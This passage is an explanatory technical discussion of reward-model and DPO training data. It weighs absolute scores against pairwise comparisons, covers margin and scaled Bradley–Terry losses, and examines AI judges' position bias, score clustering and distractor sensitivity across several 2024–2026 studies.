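DPO has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces the reward model's numbers with changes in the language model's own probabilities:

loss = −ln σ(β × (change for the chosen response − change for the rejected response))

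Each change is the natural logarithm of the response's current probability divided by its probability in the frozen copy, and the developer sets the constant β. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response has become about 150 times more probable (a change of 5), and the rejected one has become about 150 times less probable (a change of −5). The gap is then 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1, and the loss is 0.31, as before.

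Wang, Bukharin and colleagues tested whether converted scores are as good as direct comparisons for DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each and had versions of GPT-4 evaluate the results on three benchmarks:

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO on converted scores | 8.61 | 32.6 | 47.7 |
| DPO on direct comparisons | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |

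Training on direct comparisons worked better on all three benchmarks. On two of them, training on converted scores made the model worse than it had been before. These results may partly reflect how the benchmarks judge responses. The two training sets did almost equally well on MT-Bench, where the judge scores responses from 1 to 10, while direct comparisons were clearly ahead on the other two, where the judge compares responses in pairs. Bansal and colleagues' reward models also tended to do best when the evaluation used the same format as the training data.

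Preference strength made almost no difference to DPO. The plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard.

A developer can also simplify the scores before converting them. For an early Chinese chatbot, He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TeleChat Technical Report*, had annotators label each response good, medium or bad and then paired responses with different labels. Responses with the same label formed no pair. The margin was 1 for good against bad, 2/3 for medium against bad and 1/3 for good against medium, which amounts to placing "medium" closer to "good" than to "bad". Oddly, the finished reward model was right on 86.4 per cent of good–medium pairs but only 70.1 per cent of good–bad pairs, which should have been easier. Good–medium pairs made up about two thirds of the training data, which may be why. (The reported shares add up to 105 per cent, so the table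 contains at least one mistake.)

### What a minimum gap keeps and discards

Many developers require a minimum gap between the two scores in a pair, often 2 points, which can remove most pairs. If annotators used the scores from 5 to 10 in the illustrative proportions given earlier, a 2-point minimum would keep 38 per cent of pairs and a 3-point minimum only 14 per cent.

The remaining pairs are more reliable, but the rule discards many correct judgements along with the wrong ones, and the correct ones it discards tend to be subtle. It also removes every prompt whose responses all get similar scores, including easy prompts where they all score 8 or 9 and hard ones where they all score 2 or 3.

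The rule also doesn't account for absolute quality. It keeps a pair scored 4 and 1, although both responses are poor, and drops a pair scored 10 and 9. Plain Bradley–Terry and DPO then treat the remaining pairs the same, whether the gap is 2 points or 7. A scaled loss instead keeps a pair with a 1-point gap but counts it a third as much as a pair with a 3-point gap.

### A matched experiment from 2024

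Datasets of scores and datasets of comparisons usually contain different prompts and responses, which makes it hard to tell which kind of data produces better reward models. HelpSteer2-Preference solved this problem by adding comparisons to responses that already had scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained every model in the following table from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better response higher, and its overall result is the average of its accuracies in four categories.

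| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley–Terry with a margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |

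The best model trained only on scores reached 93.0, and the best trained only on comparisons reached 92.7. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. Plain Bradley–Terry, which ignores preference strength, was 1.2 points behind the scaled version.

The best result came from using both formats. The researchers trained a model to predict helpfulness scores and then continued with the scaled loss on comparisons, which raised the result from 93.0 to 93.7. To check whether longer training explained the gain, they repeated the last stage with pairs converted from the scores and got 92.9. The gain therefore came from information in the comparisons that the scores lacked, which fits the earlier finding that annotators often preferred one of two responses with equal helpfulness scores.

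The order of the two stages matters. Starting with comparisons and finishing with regression gave 92.2, which is worse than regression alone. The researchers attribute this to the Bradley–Terry model's scores, which can be as low as −35 and so produce very large errors when regression begins on a scale from 0 to 4.

This is decent evidence for combining the formats but very little for choosing one over the other. The gain from combining them was only 0.7 points, on one dataset and one benchmark, and chance alone would move a result of 93 on about 3,000 prompts by roughly half a point. The researchers also picked the best of up to four saved versions of each model by its RewardBench result, which favours versions that did well by chance. When they removed 42 training prompts that overlapped with the benchmark, their result of 93.7 fell to 93.3, a change about as large as some of the differences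 in the table.

The annotators had both responses in view when they scored them and compared them straight afterwards, so the experiment didn't test isolated scoring. Isolated scores might have been noisier, or might have added more information that the comparisons lacked. The experiment also didn't hold cost constant. The combined model used two sets of judgements, and spending the same money on scores for new responses might have helped as much.

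### Later tests of the same question

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, repeated the comparison with 40 smaller models of 0.5 to 10 billion parameters. They trained each model once by regression on HelpSteer2's scores and once with plain Bradley–Terry on HelpSteer2-Preference. Regression did better on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models, and its average lead across all 40 was 13 points.

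Much of this large difference probably comes from Bradley–Terry training that went badly. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ahrabian and colleagues got 68.7 from plain Bradley–Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with the same loss on HelpSteer2, and it got about 85 per cent of RewardBench's prompts right, though that figure counts every prompt equally, so the two aren't exactly comparable. Ahrabian and colleagues also report much more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry.

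Regression also had more data from each pair. It used ten numbers, five for each response, while plain Bradley–Terry used only the winner and excluded tied pairs. For regression, the researchers even used some of the comparisons to decide how to weight the five attributes. The study is good evidence that regression is easier to get right with a small model and a few thousand pairs, but not that scores contain more information than comparisons.

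Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the difference shrinks with stronger models and might disappear at 70 billion parameters, which would agree with the 2024 results. Their own figures hardly support this: Gemma 2 9B, one of their two examples of a stronger model, has an above-average difference of 15.8 points, and several of the smallest differences are in the weakest models.

Afsharrad and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using preference strength. In their method, the model learns boundaries that divide the gaps between its scores into grades. If the boundaries were 0.5, 1.5 and 3, for example, a gap between −0.5 and 0.5 would mean "about equal" and a gap above 3 would mean "much better". For the top grade, the loss is a margin loss with a margin learned from the data. For the grades in between, the loss also penalises gaps that are too large. Ties have their own range, so the developer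 needn't discard them.

They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on two datasets and tested each on two benchmarks, for twelve results. Their main version came first in seven. Among the older methods, the scaled loss did best in five, the margin loss in four and fixed probabilities in three. The scaled loss therefore leads less consistently than the 2024 experiment might suggest.

Learned boundaries also worked well when annotators used grades differently. When the researchers shifted every training label by one grade, the RewardBench result stayed between 80.8 and 84.6, compared with 84.3 for the original labels. Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their model put the wrong response first 282 times, against 433 for plain Bradley–Terry. Its errors were smaller too, averaging 0.5 points against 3.8, but this is weaker evidence because the scores have no fixed unit. A model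 whose scores all lie closer together will make smaller errors in points without being any more accurate.

### What recent reward models train on

Despite the 2024 result, two of the largest recent efforts to build open reward models rely on comparisons alone. HelpSteer3-Preference contains graded comparisons but no scores for single responses. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used it to train reward models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the scaled loss. They stopped using RewardBench because the best models already scored above 95 per cent and some prompts contained clues to which response was better. In the maths prompts, for instance, the better and worse responses mark their final answers in different formats.

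They turned to RM-Bench, where a rejected response may differ from the chosen one by a single wrong word, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their results include an awkward one for the case for combining formats:

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Best 2024 model, trained on scores and then comparisons | 70.7 | 66.9 |
| Scaled loss on the same 2024 comparisons, without the scores | 77.3 | 68.6 |
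| Scaled loss on the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| Scaled loss on the multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 |

The model that used both formats did worse than one that used only the comparisons. The later models started from a newer version of Llama, which may explain the difference. Still, the result means that the 0.7-point gain on RewardBench needs confirmation on harder benchmarks.

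Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, also dropped preference strength. They gathered 40 million pairs, mostly from public datasets, kept 26 million after checks by people and AI models, and trained eight reward models with plain Bradley–Terry. Their model based on Qwen3-8B averaged 79.3 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model they tested, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

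They chose pairs partly for practical reasons. They cite evidence that scoring responses one at a time works better, but thought it impractical to hold human annotators and AI judges to one shared standard. Pairs also make datasets easier to merge. Scores from different projects have no common scale, but a developer can pool "chosen" and "rejected" labels from dozens of projects without converting them.

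Liu, Zeng and colleagues also looked at existing reward models based on Gemma 2 27B and found that none of those with a modified loss matched the original's average across the benchmarks. They limit this finding to that family of models. Their success doesn't show that comparisons are better than scores, because they had thousands of times more pairs than HelpSteer2-Preference. It does suggest that preference strength is less necessary when there are enough carefully checked pairs, perhaps because a model can infer the distances between responses from many plain wins and losses.

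A reward model trained on comparisons can also give meaningful scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues used HelpSteer3-Preference to train generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. The best of these reached 84.2 on RM-Bench, and 85.5 when the researchers averaged 32 scores for each response. But a single judgement takes more than 100 times as much computing as one from an ordinary reward model, so generative models are impractical for most reinforcement learning, which needs a score for every new response.

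## When the annotator is a language model

Much of what makes absolute scoring difficult for people doesn't apply to an AI judge. It doesn't get tired or remember the previous response it scored. If developers make it always give its most probable answer (greedy decoding), it will normally give the same text the same score every time. One judge can also score an entire dataset, so there are no differences between strict and lenient annotators to correct for. But when AI judges compare responses, their choice can depend on which one comes first, and when they score, they tend to use only a few of the available numbers.

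### Two runs for every comparison

The usual remedy for order effects is to run each comparison twice, swapping the responses the second time. Suppose an AI judge compares B and C from the sea-salt example, and being first adds 1 point to a response's score in the units of the Bradley–Terry model. If C is truly better by 0.5, the difference is 1.5 when C comes first, and the judge gives C an 82 per cent chance of being better. When C comes second, the difference is −0.5 and the chance is 38 per cent. The average is 60 per cent, so C correctly wins. A developer who can see only the judge's choices would have to call the pair a tie, because the judge picked the first response both times.

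*Pairwise or Pointwise?* averaged probabilities in this way. It left out GPT models partly because they strongly favoured one position and didn't provide the probabilities needed to correct for it.

Newer judges may show less position bias. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five judges, including GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.5-Flash, make the same 232,009 comparisons of people's reactions to news posts. Each pair appeared in one order only. The first reaction won 45 to 52 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties, depending on the judge and the emotion. If the stronger reaction was equally likely to come first or second, the overall bias was small. Even a small bias can decide close pairs, though, and it may be larger for chatbot responses.

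Swapping the order doubles the number of judgements, which was already high. Five responses need five scores, but comparing every pair in both orders takes 20 judgements, and the judge has to process 40 responses instead of five. Eight responses need 56 judgements instead of eight.

Showing a judge more than two responses at once saves work, but it can also make the ranking of two responses depend on a third. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested this by having Llama 3 models rank three responses before and after one was replaced. The order of the other two reversed in 10.5 per cent of cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and 7.1 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one. When the replaced response came first in the prompt instead of last, the figures rose to 17.0 and 13.5 per cent. Isolated scores can't change in this way, because the judge never sees the other responses.

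### Scores that pile up on a few numbers

Licht and colleagues had several language models score political texts from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the campaign adverts either a 1 or an 8. Other models' scores clustered on other numbers, and the models often agreed only moderately, even within one model family. One possible cause is that some numbers are much more common than others in their training text. In one large training dataset, "25 percent" appears about 5 million times, and "24 percent" or "26 percent" only about 1 million.

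The scores in *AIR* also bunched together. Of the 17 models that supplied responses, 15 had average scores between 6.1 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 9. A model with 2 billion parameters averaged 6.90, and one with 72 billion averaged 7.05. Many of the prompts may have been easy, but the scores probably missed some real differences.

Developers who have access to a judge's probabilities can average the possible scores, as they do for *Apertus 1.5*. This spreads the scores out only if the judge is unsure, and Llama-3.3-70B was so confident that its averages stayed bunched. Without examples in the prompt, its averaged scores ranked the adverts nearly as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.89, close to Qwen-2.5-72B's 0.91. But on a scale from 0 to 1, Llama's scores had a typical error of 0.29, compared with 0.13 for Qwen. Scores like Llama's are good enough for ordering texts but misleading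 about the distances between them, which matters if a developer filters or weights pairs by the difference in their scores.

### Six ways to prompt a judge

He and colleagues tested how the judge's instructions affect the model that learns from its scores. For each of six strategies, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored four responses per prompt from 0 to 9. The researchers turned the scores into pairs and used 30,000 of them to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The prompts, the number of pairs and the training settings stayed the same. They then repeated the test with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and once more with prompts from UltraFeedback. These are the trained models' averages on five benchmarks:

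| What the judge saw and did | Main test | Qwen as judge | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response, no guidelines | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Two responses, no guidelines | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Two responses, short guidelines | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Two responses, explanation before scoring | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
| Two responses, short guidelines and explanation | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
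| Two responses, explanation and questions written for each prompt | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |

(The model averaged 34.03 before this training. Three of the published averages don't match the benchmark results behind them, so the table gives recalculated ones.)

Scoring one response at a time came first in all three tests, ahead of the best paired strategy by 1.7, 1.5 and 0.7 points. He et al. suggest that showing the judge two responses overloads it with context. The consistency is encouraging, but they give no margins of error. The ranking of the paired strategies also changes from test to test, so differences of half a point between them probably mean little.

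The experiment by He and colleagues is weaker evidence about the choice of format than it seems. The judge wrote scores even when it saw two responses, so the experiment didn't test a plain choice between them. It also didn't test scoring single responses with guidelines, because the judge got guidelines only when it saw two responses.

The guidelines also lacked detail somewhat. They described both a 6 and a 7 as a strong response with minor room for improvement, which gave the judge no way to tell the two scores apart. In the most detailed condition, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt, and the judge had to base its scores on the number of "yes" answers. This condition came last every time, which shows that a checklist written by a small model can do harm but isn't a reason to abandon carefully written guidelines.

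Other evidence suggests that guidance can help with single scoring. When Licht and colleagues put five example texts in the prompt, most of their judges' scores came closer to the human reference. Qwen-2.5-7B's rank correlation on texts about immigration rose from 0.63 to 0.81. Choosing examples to mark particular points on the scale made no consistent difference compared with choosing them at random.

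A separate test in *AIR*, which compared three ways to score a single response, raises a further doubt about the main result. The model trained using one greedy score did 1.9 points better than the model trained using the average of five randomly sampled scores, and 1.4 points better than the one trained using a probability-weighted average. *AIR* suggests that averaging added noise from random sampling and from the way models process numbers. Another possible reason is that averaging turns ties into tiny differences, so more pairs have a nearly arbitrary winner.

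The researchers also averaged the paired strategies' scores over both orders of the responses to cancel order effects, while the winning single-response strategy used one unaveraged score. If averaging alone can lower a strategy's result by 1 to 2 points, it might explain most of the 1.98-point difference between seeing one response and seeing two.

### What scores are good for once a developer has them

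The choice of pairs had larger effects than the judge's instructions. Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points led to results that were 1.29 better than those from pairs that differed by 1 point, and 5.42 better than those from pairs that differed by 4 or more. He et al. think that small gaps are noisy and that the model learns only obvious differences from large ones.

The level of the scores mattered even more. Training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave results 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less, even though the score gaps were distributed the same way in both sets. A 9 paired with a 7 was thus more useful than a 3 paired with a 1. A model may still learn something from a pair of bad answers, as Lambert says, but apparently less. Response quality may not be the only cause, since high scores are also more common on easy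 prompts and from strong models.

He and colleagues also used scores to choose prompts. The judge scored five responses to each prompt, and they found that prompts whose scores had a variance of 1.5 or less worked best. The sea-salt scores of 8, 7, 7, 5 and 5 have a variance of 1.44, so this prompt would just qualify. A's score of 8 is 3 points above D's and E's, so the pairs A–D and A–E would also meet the other two conditions. All of these filters need scores, so they couldn't be applied to plain comparisons.

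Choosing responses by score alone can also produce poor training data. In another test, every chosen response came from other models and every rejected one from the model being trained. Training lowered that model's average on three benchmarks from 16.87 to 15.88, while training with a balanced mix of sources raised it to 29.39. If the other models are stronger, a developer who always picks the highest-scored response could move towards the first arrangement by accident.

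When He and colleagues added their recommendations one at a time, using 14,000 pairs, the average benchmark score rose from 40.37 to 45.68. Single scoring contributed 1.78 points of the gain, and the selection of pairs and prompts contributed the rest. The gain may be slightly overstated, because they tested the combination on the same benchmarks they had used to find the recommendations.

### When irrelevant features win comparisons

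*Pairwise or Pointwise?* tests whether a judge can ignore three "distractors", features that shouldn't count: an assertive tone, long and complicated wording, and flattering politeness. The judges were versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared responses in pairs, with ties allowed and results averaged over both orders, or scored each response alone from 1 to 7.

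The first experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs and including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote responses that followed every rule, then rewrote them to add a distractor without breaking any rules. The judges were told to consider only the rules, so the right answer was always a tie. They gave both versions the same score 85 to 93 per cent of the time in absolute scoring, but declared a tie only 2 to 7 per cent of the time in comparisons.

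Part of this difference comes from the design, because a response that follows every rule should get a 7 and a more assertive version can't get an 8. The researchers also describe their scores as probability-weighted averages, which would almost never be exactly equal. They must have rounded them or used the most likely score when they counted ties. Still, the judges had a tie option in the comparisons and rarely used it.

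The second experiment used ordinary questions from MT-Bench. The researchers recorded which of two responses a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing response with a distractor, and asked again. They counted a flip if the rewritten response now won:

| Judge | Flips in comparisons | Flips in scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
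| Qwen2.5, 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

The averages are about 35 per cent for comparisons and 9 per cent for scores. The three distractors had nearly equal effects, and larger judges were no more resistant to them overall.

The researchers' explanation is that comparing two responses draws attention to their differences, including unimportant ones. If both follow the rules equally well, tone may be the only difference between them, and a judge that has to choose will use it. A judge that sees one response has no second tone to compare and can only check the response against the criteria. The researchers add that small models may use a confident tone or a long answer as a shortcut for judging quality. This is plausible, but the experiment changed both what the judges saw and what they wrote. Having the judges score two responses shown together would have shown which change made them easier to distract.

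The 35 per cent may also include some reasonable changes in preference. The rewriting model was instructed not to change the facts, but a weak answer may be clearer when rewritten in polished expert prose, and there was no neutral rewrite to compare it with. One could even argue that absolute scoring simply misses real improvements along with false ones.

A third experiment answers this objection fairly well, at least for rules that a program can check. The researchers wrote responses that broke one, two or three formatting rules and made them more assertive. Without the assertive tone, scores and comparisons both usually identified the better response. With it, comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the worse response broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of scores hardly changed. The scores were therefore sensitive enough to reflect a broken rule, even though the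 tone barely affected them.

Distractors can also affect rankings of models. When the researchers made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons but much less in one based on scores.

### Two results from 2026 that favour comparing

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to comfort some people and challenge others, depending on their situation. They had AI judges find which of a model's replies came closest to the approach people took in Reddit replies. The judges used two scales, one for how comforting or challenging a reply is and one for how well it supports a realistic view and the person's own decisions.

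Researchers tested two methods on 300 situations with six candidate replies each. In the first, a judge rated every reply separately, and the researchers calculated how far each candidate was from the human reply. In the second, the judge saw a candidate next to the human reply and rated the difference directly, with the two replies shown in both orders. Two judges, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, agreed on which of two candidates was closer to the human reply 87.7 per cent of the time with the direct method and 74.6 per cent with separate ratings. The correlation between the judges' preferences was 0.71 with the direct method and 0.36 with separate ratings.

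The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable an average of k judgements will be if single judgements have a correlation of r:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

To reach 0.8, a developer would need about seven separate ratings of each candidate but only 1.6 direct comparisons. (If the correlation of 0.71 already includes both orders, each comparison takes two runs, so the real cost is about three runs.)

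Two judges may agree because they share a bias. When Kumar and colleagues checked the judgements against human rankings, the advantage of direct comparison was smaller. Direct comparisons matched the majority 73 per cent of the time, and separate ratings 63 to 69 per cent. Their method also differed from ordinary pairwise comparison because the judge compared every candidate with the same human reply, and it assessed the approach of the advice rather than its quality. For quality, separate ratings were fairly reliable, with a correlation of 0.59 between the judges on replies from the same model, and Kumar and colleagues used these ratings for training.

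Shi and colleagues tested newer and stronger judges. Their data came from British participants who had rated their own reactions to news posts from 1 to 7 for arousal (how stirred up they felt), dominance (how much in control) and valence (how positive). A judge saw a post and a profile of the person, and had to estimate the reaction. It either gave a score from 1 to 7 or compared the reaction with about 60 others, half from the same person to different posts and half from different people to the same post. Shi and colleagues turned the comparisons into Elo ratings. This table shows how often each method put two reactions in the same order as the human ratings, with a tie counting as half:

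| | GPT-5.4, scores | GPT-5.4, comparisons | Gemini-3.5-Flash, scores | Gemini-3.5-Flash, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 68.3% | 70.1% | 68.5% | 70.6% |
| Dominance | 70.6% | 74.6% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| Valence | 75.5% | 77.1% | 76.5% | 76.5% |

Comparing was better in five of the six cases and equal in the sixth. But each judge made 232,009 comparisons and only 4,926 direct scores, about 47 comparisons per score. Rounding also put the scores at a disadvantage, because whole numbers from 1 to 7 tie much more often than Elo ratings, which almost never do. If 20 per cent of the pairs had tied scores, and a finer scale could have ordered 60 per cent of those correctly, the scores would have gained 2 points, about the size of the advantage comparing had for arousal.

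This method is also hard to apply to preference data because it needs many comparisons. In a separate test on harmful content, Shi and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off only after about 53 comparisons per item, but a prompt with five responses offers four opponents for each response. To avoid repeating the comparisons for every new item, Shi and colleagues used them to train a 9-billion-parameter model that scores an item in a single step. On judgements of harm, its average error was 0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the 0.164 of a model trained directly on human ratings.

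### Why the results differ

Finer scores remove some of the conflict. Licht and colleagues also found that comparisons beat plain scores, but probability-weighted scores generally did as well as comparisons or better. With five examples in the prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B's weighted scores had rank correlations with the human reference of 0.87 for immigration texts, 0.92 for adverts and 0.66 for speeches in Congress. Its comparisons reached 0.84, 0.87 and 0.56, although they used many more judgements per text. The reference came from human comparisons, which if anything should have favoured comparing. Shi and colleagues didn't test weighted scores, so GPT-5.4 might have done better with them. But developers can't always get the probabilities. For more than 90 per cent of texts, GPT-4o's interface left out the probability of at least one possible score.

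Coarse scores may also help explain why absolute scoring resists distractors. Suppose an assertive tone adds half a point to a judge's impression of a response. When the judge compares two equally good responses, the assertive one wins every time. When it scores them in whole numbers, the extra half point changes the rounded score only about half the time, and the other pairs tie. But rounding hides a real improvement of half a point just as often. Coarse scores can therefore help a judge on a test with planted distractors and hurt it on a test of small but real differences.

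How well absolute scoring works also depends on the task. It succeeded most clearly with formatting rules, which a judge can check without seeing another response. Kumar and colleagues' judges had to decide how challenging a piece of advice was, which is hard to rate without other advice to compare it with. Overall quality falls between these cases because it includes facts that a judge can check and matters of style that it can't, and distractors distort judgments of style the most.

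The size of the difference between the two items explains less. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, distractors did the most harm when the real difference was small, which might suggest keeping comparisons for clear cases, where developers need them least. In Shi and colleagues' data, the advantage of comparing was about the same for reactions one point apart as for all pairs, so comparing wasn't especially helpful for close decisions.

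The studies also measured success differently. A judge can match human labels well and still produce worse training data, so high agreement with people or with other judges is only indirect evidence about training. When He and colleagues replaced the Llama judge with a dedicated reward model, the reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench against the judge's 84.0, but the model trained on the reward model's scores did 1.4 points worse. *AIR* tested training directly and favoured scoring one response at a time. Kumar and colleagues also trained models on each of their two kinds of judgement, and found a slight advantage for direct comparisons. The model trained on comparisons took the intended approach in 32.2 per cent of situations, against 30.1 per cent for the one trained on separate ratings. That difference was not much larger than the variation between repeated training runs, and the judgements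 concerned the approach of the advice, not its overall quality.

Most of the evidence for absolute scoring comes from judges released in 2024, which are several generations behind current models. The 2026 studies used newer judges but planted no distractors, so they don't show whether those judges are harder to distract. A developer can test this by having a model rewrite the losing responses in a few hundred pairs, once in a neutral style and once in an assertive one, and counting how many results flip under absolute scoring and under pairwise comparison.
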